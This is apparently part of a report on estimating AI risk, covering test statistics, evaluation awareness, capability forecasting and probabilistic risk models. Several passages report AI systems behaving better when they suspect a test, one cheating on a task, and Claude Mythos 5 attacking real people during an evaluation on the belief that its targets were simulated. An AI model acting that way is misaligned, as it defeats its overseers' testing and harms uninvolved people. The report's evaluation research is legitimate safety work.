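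Small measurement errors also become larger errors in the forecast. In the example above, if the one-in-1,000 figure were 10^−4.5 instead of 10^−4, the forecast for 100,000 requests would drop from 1 in 60 to about 1 in 340.

The method only works for unwanted behaviour that a tester can name and recognise, so it can't find behaviour that nobody has listed. It also assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, but attackers change their requests when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses. It still covers far more than its closest predecessor, Wu and Hilton (2024), which forecast how often an AI system would produce one particular word or word fragment in response to artificial prompts.

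### When an AI system recognises a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. Unlike aircraft software, a frontier AI system can often work out that it is being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese systems went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI systems before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening.

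Suppose that a system never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and that it suspects a test in 95% of trials. Of three million clean trials, only 150,000 are then evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3/150,000, or 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times higher than the 1 in a million calculated from all the trials. Even that limit is optimistic, because it holds only if the remaining 5% of trials are a fair sample of real use and the system suspected nothing whenever it didn't mention testing.

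More tests of the same kind cannot rule out a system that passes every test but fails in real use. An evaluator might be 99% sure that a system fails once in 10,000 tasks, whether in tests or in real use, and give a 1% chance that it passes every test but fails once in 100 real tasks. If the system then passes 100,000 tests, the evaluator should be over 99% sure of the second possibility, because a system that failed once in 10,000 tests would almost certainly have failed by then. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives a similar result for ordinary software, where passing more tests can eventually lower confidence if the results may be correlated. A real evaluator would also consider that the system might never fail at all. But passing more tests doesn't change the odds between a system that never fails and one that fails only in real use, because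 both would pass every test.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six AI systems in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, so clean test results would have understated their safety. Telling a system that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowered it if the purpose was wrong.

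Other results suggest that tests can make models look safer than they are. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing some internal signals associated with fake or suspicious content reduced its mentions of testing and increased its misaligned behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The result need not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line revealed what the test was measuring.

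So a developer can't apply a standard correction for a model's awareness that it is being tested. It needs to know how much that awareness changes the behaviour in question, and in which direction. Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

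A failed test is harder to dismiss than a passed one. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the system often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the system appears to believe nothing is real.

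The most direct remedy is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers take recent conversations with an earlier AI system, remove identifying details, and have the new system respond in the earlier one's place. The requests are therefore real, and the new system has fewer clues that it is being tested. Some suspicion remains, but a comment on the forum post *Predicting LLM safety before release* notes that AI systems also mention being tested during real use, for instance when a tool returns an error. Differences between tests and real use distort the inference from one to the other, so some suspicion in both does less damage than suspicion in tests alone.

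Replayed conversations can't include uses that a more capable system will make possible, and a replay of n conversations that finds no failures is subject to the same 3/n limit. Checking whether the replay is realistic requires data from after release, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues for any measure of test awareness. Outside evaluators also lack access to the private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges, so often only the developer can run the most informative test of its own system.

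## Can a new capability be forecast from earlier AI systems?

A developer can't test an AI system before building it, but it has test results from earlier systems. If those results rose steadily, the developer can extend the trend to estimate what the next system will be able to do. This works very well for some quantities, but they tend to be the ones least directly related to harm.

### From computing power to test scores

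Most frontier AI systems begin their training by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The training loss measures how badly a system does this, so lower is better. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 systems of different sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If a developer divides extra computing power sensibly between a larger system and more text, the curve is roughly

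L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, b is about 0.15, so each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the loss above E. If that part of the loss is 0.50 today, it should be about 0.35 with ten times the computing power and 0.25 with a hundred times.

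The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from systems trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its computing power. Using systems trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, the company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming exercises. But OpenAI found some abilities harder to predict. On a test of judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of its outcome, earlier systems had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

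Test scores are harder to forecast than loss because loss averages over all kinds of text, and a particular skill may affect only a tiny part of that average. Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed published attempts to forecast scores in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that scores followed a predictable curve in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could also change the shape of the curve.

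The loss formula describes only the initial training on text, so it also leaves out much of what has driven recent progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists three other drivers: further training by trial and error, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets a system act as an agent.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

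In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small AI systems did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. On one set of arithmetic problems, scores stayed near zero while computing power grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller systems.

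Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring method had produced many of the jumps. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A system that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, earns the mark with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
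|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays close to zero and then jumps. A short test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, a system that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero about nine times in ten and seem to have no ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jumps largely disappeared. In one large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps came from two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

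Partial credit can give forecasters an early warning, but it doesn't make the danger gradual. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over, so for this kind of harm the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", in which a full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the best system before Claude Mythos Preview, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview.

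Some jumps in AI capabilities probably have little to do with how they are scored. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which uses the company's own index of robot-control systems, reports no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. Over the next three months, the leading system's odds, the company's measure of relative skill, rose 21-fold. Nine of the ten top-ranked systems in November were less than three months old, and general-purpose language systems had taken first and second place from systems designed for robots. A forecaster who extrapolated from the record of dedicated robot controllers would have used the wrong reference class.

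### One scale for many tests

Long trends are hard to measure because tests wear out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that systems tend to reach the top of a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) within one to three years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each AI system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is then

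1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. How fast scores rise around that point depends on the benchmark's slope. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 1. A system with a capability of 162 should score about 5%, and one with 166 about 73%. If the slope is only 0.1, the same four-point increase in capability raises the score from 43% to 52%. A forecaster can therefore predict a system's capability correctly and still be far off in predicting its score on a particular test.

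A single overall score also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software, at 167. Epoch recalculates the scale as results arrive, which is presumably why Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief* of October 23.

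Benchmarks can be poor evidence. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch had recently judged one benchmark sound and three flawed, and lacked the information to judge four more. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI systems on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

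### A network that no AI system had beaten

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network harder than The Last Ones. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for AI systems to find. AISI gave three OpenAI systems a goal and left them to work without human help, with their safeguards against hacking switched off.

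| AI system | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

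In some ways the test was easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the AI systems more access at the start than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same extra access, so the error probably doesn't explain why its successors did so much better. The test was harder in that the systems had no internet access and no human expert to guide them. AISI considers the results a lower limit on what the systems can do.

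Before GPT-6 Astra's runs, an analyst might have estimated its success rate from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. If Sol had failed twelve times out of twelve, the reasoning used for clean safety tests would put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 22%, and Laplace's rule would give an estimate of 7%. But if GPT-6 Astra's true success rate had been 22%, its chance of succeeding eleven times out of eleven would have been less than 1 in 10 million.

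More tests of GPT-5.6 Sol would have made the forecast for GPT-6 Astra worse. After 1,000 failures, Laplace's rule would have given a 0.1% chance of success on the next attempt. That would have been a good estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, but the rule assumes that the next attempt is like the earlier ones, and GPT-6 Astra was a different model.

Epoch's formula helps explain why. When every AI system scores zero on a test, the results show that the test is too hard, but not by how much. The next system might need three more points of capability or thirty. Thesis9 reports that AISI can't say exactly how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks. On Epoch's index, Lee puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, only four points below GPT-6 Astra. In hindsight, Zero Energy behaved like a benchmark with a steep slope, but nobody could have measured that slope before a system succeeded.

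The result of zero also depended partly on how hard AISI tried to get GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed. Thesis9 adds that the model might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing budget or different instructions.

Tests with several levels of difficulty reveal more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, compares the same two systems on challenges involving real software and hardware.

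| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol clearly had some of the relevant skill, though its record on Zero Energy did not show it. But nobody could have predicted from its 17% score on the hard challenges that its successor would succeed on Zero Energy every time. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero on the elite challenges is an equally poor guide to what the next system will be able to do.

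AISI itself had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", according to its chief executive (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a success until 2027 (Geo News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Both Astra systems also carried out original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

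### How forecasts have fared

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking task that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over two years, the slower rate implies an eightfold increase and the faster one about a 34-fold increase. AISI therefore already had reason to distrust its trend lines before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

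AISI had checked whether the February estimate depended on any one AI system by leaving out each in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that the line fitted past systems well, but it could not show whether future systems would follow it. The tests were also becoming too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even though AISI had tightly limited its computing budget.

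A forecast also depends on the starting date of the trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Forecasters have to judge which period the future will resemble, because they can't determine this from the data.

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with results, including some of his own.

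| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task completed 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

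The general public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most, yet expected AI to reach 97% on it only in 2030. Forecasts about research mathematics were even further off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

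Todd attributes much of his error to not knowing, in early 2025, whether AI progress would continue at the faster pace it had reached in 2024. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also paid too little attention to the shape of the curve. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Some forecasts were too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Some abilities arrived years earlier than expected without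 large economic effects, so forecasting those effects directly from test scores would have overestimated them.

The Epoch index has been a better guide to the direction of progress than to its speed. According to an Epoch data insight from September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before. Epoch's newsletter of November 11 then reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the trend and five points above the previous record. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months. Extending a straight line through the scores from before 2024, or from before November 2026, would have correctly predicted improvement but underestimated its speed.

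One change of pace affected most of the measures at once, so these misses are not separate pieces of evidence that forecasts are always too low. A shared cause can also make agreement between measures misleading. If developers train their systems on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, several indices can rise together without an equal rise in ability elsewhere. Past underestimates don't guarantee future ones, and a forecaster who now doubles every prediction could overshoot if progress slows.

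### Safety margins and test dates

A developer doesn't need an exact forecast to decide when to prepare. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the system had reached "Critical", the company's highest category of hacking ability. It therefore expanded its tests of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof. The trend supports this kind of decision because preparing too early takes some money and time, while preparing too late could expose many people to attacks.

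Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before an AI system can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and its best current system can complete 10-hour tasks. The task length would have to double twice. If each doubling takes eight months, as AISI first estimated, the developer has 16 months. At the later estimate of 4.7 months, it has just over nine months, and if doubling now takes three months, it has six. Nobody knows which rate will apply, so the developer should plan for six months or less and test more often as the gap closes.

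Testing should also continue between named releases. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the test network The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the version AISI had tested before. It also completed another network that every other AI system had failed to complete.

Estimating the probability of harm requires much more than a capability forecast. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes are strong evidence about what happens when someone directs it at that network with the model's safeguards off. They don't measure how many people will try something similar, how often the safeguards will stop them, or whether a company's security staff will notice in time. AISI says its trend can't show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well these abilities will work against defended systems.

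## Can the risk be built up from steps that can each be estimated?

There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes, but a catastrophe would have to happen in steps, and there is data on some of those steps. For example, testers know how often requests get past an AI system's safeguards, and researchers can watch novices attempt laboratory work. If analysts can estimate the probability of every step, they can use the rules of probability to calculate the chance of the whole sequence. Nuclear engineers developed this approach for reactor accidents, and a few groups now apply it to AI.

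### From an attempt to a harm

Suppose a person with no laboratory training decides to make a dangerous virus with an AI system's help. An event tree starts from that decision and splits into a success branch and a failure branch at each later step. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Chance, if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| The person gets past the AI system's safeguards | 10% |
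| The person completes the laboratory work | 5% |
| Nobody stops the person in time | 50% |
| The virus causes an outbreak | 20% |

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.05%, or one outbreak in 2,000 attempts. If ten people tried each year, an outbreak would occur about once every 200 years. The other branches end in failed experiments, arrests or a release that infects nobody.

The condition in the column heading is easy to forget. Someone who can defeat the safeguards is probably also better than average in a laboratory, so the success rate of ordinary novices would underestimate the chance of success on this branch. Multiplying the figures is correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, but if they are separate averages, it is correct only when the steps are independent.

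A fault tree works backward from a bad outcome to its causes. For example, a person could get dangerous help from an AI system by getting past a company's safeguards or by downloading a capable system that has none. Engineers draw this as an OR gate, because either cause is enough. Getting past the safeguards might require the system to fail to refuse, a filter to miss the answer and a monitoring team to miss the account. An AND gate joins these three failures, because all of them must happen.

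For independent causes, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities, and an OR gate with causes p and q gives p + q − pq. Suppose all three safeguards fail together 1 time in 8,000, and there is a 10% chance that a suitable unprotected system is available. The chance of dangerous help is then 10.01%, and making the safeguards ten times better would hardly change it. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that produce the outcome. Here the availability of an unprotected system is a cut set with one member, and it accounts for nearly all the risk.

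### Three safeguards with one weakness

The figure of 1 in 8,000 assumes that each safeguard misses 5% of attempts and that the misses are independent, since 0.05³ is 0.000125. Now suppose the safeguards share a weakness, such as a way of disguising requests that can fool all of them. The weakness is present one time in ten and raises each miss rate to 32%. Otherwise each safeguard misses 2%. The average is still 5%, but the chance that all three fail is

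0.1 × 0.32³ + 0.9 × 0.02³ = 0.0033

or about 1 in 305. That is 26 times the estimate for independent safeguards. As with the mortgage bonds, testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the difference.

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each item has a table giving its probability for every state of its causes. Here, arrows run from "shared weakness" to each safeguard. The network can also be used to update these probabilities. Once one safeguard has missed an attempt, the probability of the shared weakness rises from 10% to 64%, and the chance that a second safeguard will miss the same attempt rises from 5% to 21%. If both miss, the third misses 31% of the time. Multiplying 5%, 21% and 31% gives the same 1 in 305.

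The calculation also helps a developer choose what to fix. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the failure rate to about 1 in 950. Removing the weakness from the existing three, so that each always missed 2%, would reduce the rate to 1 in 125,000.

Modeling dependence takes a lot of work, however, because any two inputs might be related. Five inputs have ten such pairs, and ten inputs have 45. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence with little justification. But an AI system's abilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so several steps of an attack can become easier at once.

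### Filling in one step

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the laboratory step. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI systems and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

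Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the AI group's true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. An analyst who put the two percentages straight into an event tree would conclude that AI makes an outbreak less likely, which so few successes can't support.

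Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial showed signs of a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that people with AI were 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks as people without it (range 0.7 to 2.4). For a typical task of this kind, the estimate was 1.4 times (range 0.7 to 2.6).

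An analyst could use the first of these ratios to raise the 6.6% success rate without AI to about 8.7%, with a range from roughly 4.5% to 15.5%. That range is too narrow because the 6.6% is itself uncertain. The 8.7% also applies to only one branch of the tree, since the participants had an equipped laboratory and AI systems with their safety filters off, and did not have to obtain materials or carry out the whole process. To cover a real attempt, the analyst would have to add steps for those things and estimate each one.

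The result is weak evidence about later AI systems. The systems in the trial often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and chemicals to use, and a newer system that got these right would remove the same obstacle for every user at once. People may also get better at using AI. The participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the system to examine. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on AISI's Zero Energy network were a poor guide to its successor's performance, and there is no reason to expect laboratory failures to be a better guide. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

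The success rate without AI should stay useful for longer, because it does not depend on which AI system is current. So a good trial still provides estimates for part of the tree after the AI systems it tested are out of date.

### A published model of cyberattacks

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that established methods of risk analysis have had limited use in frontier AI so far. Touzet and colleagues found that most existing work either builds scenarios or estimates numbers, but does not connect the two. Analysts then tend to quantify whatever is easy to measure, which may not be the step that matters most.

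Much of the scenario work has gone into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn that these cannot replace a risk model. The writer of a safety case looks for the least evidence that would support the claim of safety, and can leave out whole routes to harm.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the first attempts to do both parts together. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, they calculated

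yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, then estimated how AI would change them. (A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general procedure.)

The most detailed example is a ransomware attack on a smaller company, in which criminals copy the company's data, encrypt it and demand payment. The table shows some of the inputs for an attack without AI, with low and high figures marking the ends of a 90% range.

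| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of then running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of gaining wider access rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |

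Murray and colleagues list nine uncertain technical steps. Multiplying the most likely values gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying the low values gives 0.1%, and multiplying the high values gives 43%, which is almost 400 times as much. If the errors in the nine estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and the top of the range is only about twelve times the bottom by a rough calculation. But if the analysts have misjudged how skilled attackers are in general, most of the errors will be in the same direction. Dependence between errors can therefore matter as much as dependence between the steps.

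Each input also depends on a chain of assumptions. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started with about 700 criminal affiliates, then kept only those organised in groups of the right size, those that attack smaller companies, and so on, until about ten remained. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from a group's working capacity, 350 from records of past successes and 400 from how often a group would need to be paid, and settled on 200.

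The estimate of 350 attempts assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. If only 5% did, the same records would imply 700 attempts, and the number of successful attacks would not change. An analyst who varied the number of attempts and the success rate separately would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty.

Murray and colleagues used two hacking benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Human experts judged how each factor in the ransomware example would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, an AI system playing various experts made the estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew values from all the ranges to produce a distribution of possible yearly losses.

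With AI systems as capable as those of October 2025, the expected loss rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve even the hardest tasks chosen. In the ransomware example, human experts sometimes expected an increase more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. A small chance of very large losses also pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their own results.

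The expected loss fell in the two remaining scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly an artifact of the method. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average well above the most likely value. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average fell even where they expected little change.

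Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Their model leaves out new defences and assumes that attackers can use the AI system's full capabilities, both of which could make the estimates too high. It also leaves out kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, which could make the total too low. Its "current" AI systems are those of October 2025, before any had completed AISI's simulated networks.

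Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought many such models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptably low. There are also no catastrophes to check the models against. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial checks, such as seeing whether the same inputs remain the most important when the estimates change. Two models can give different estimates of the total loss but the same answer about which countermeasure would reduce it most.

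### The nuclear precedent

In the early 1970s, American regulators had no record of meltdowns at large commercial reactors. But pumps, valves and power supplies had failed many times, and engineers could combine those failure rates to estimate the risk of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees together. Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and described its accident probabilities as uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction.

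A few months before the final version came out, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The plant avoided a meltdown, but the fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled, at the same time, emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis examined the study for the Commission. The group considered the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that their error bounds were "greatly understated". In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

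Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident involved both. Touzet and colleagues say the accident brought the method into much wider use.

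By the time of the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one core-melt accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number was 0.7. There were three major ones (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima). If the estimate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 4%. At five times the estimated rate, the top of the study's range, the expected number would be 3.6.

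This is a loose test, because the study covered two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. Fukushima's reactors were closer to one of the designs in the study, but a tsunami flooded the backup generators of several reactors at once. The central estimate was probably too low for the world as a whole, mainly because of failures with a shared cause, but it was far closer than the Aaa ratings on CDOs.

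Nuclear engineers had two advantages over AI developers. Their components had long failure records and changed slowly, and an estimate of 1 in 20,000 a year is high enough for an industry with hundreds of reactors to test within a few decades. In 1979, following the Lewis review, the Commission also set up a programme that estimates how close each serious incident at an American plant came to damaging the core. AI developers could make similar estimates for incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, if they recorded them in enough detail.

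Nuclear regulators do not rely on these probabilities alone. They also require a plant to withstand a fixed list of severe accidents under pessimistic assumptions, however unlikely those accidents are. The US Navy is stricter still. According to Touzet and colleagues, it does not accept probability estimates as evidence when it certifies that a submarine will stay watertight, because nobody can verify the estimates.

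### When the argument itself is wrong

Even a careful tree can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(event) = P(sound) × P(event if sound) + P(flawed) × P(event if flawed)

Suppose a risk model gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and that the catastrophe would then have a 10% chance of happening. The model's estimate adds about 0.000001 to the total probability and the possible flaw adds 0.001, so the total is about 1 in 1,000. If analysts refined the model until it gave one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 1,000.

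Expert teams make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would play almost no part in the reaction, an error that checking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

One objection is that the 1% and the 10% are themselves guesses. Someone who preferred 0.5% and 2% would get about 1 in 10,000 instead. A critic could also question those guesses, then question the reasons for doubting them, and never reach a firm number.

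Anyone who relies on the one-in-a-million figure has to justify it, even if 1 in 1,000 is not the right answer. The figure holds only if the chance that the model is flawed, multiplied by the chance of the event if it is, comes to much less than one in a million. If the event has a 10% chance when the model is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be well below 1 in 100,000. Past risk models give little support for such confidence. Moody's put the default risk of the UBS CPDO even lower, and it defaulted within eight months.

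This reply is weaker when other evidence shows that the event is rare. A mistake in calculating lottery odds does not give each ticket a 10% chance of winning, because anyone can see how few people win. No such record exists for an unprecedented AI harm. If the model fails, the analyst still has to estimate how likely the harm is, and that answer sets a floor under the overall estimate that adding detail to the model can't lower.

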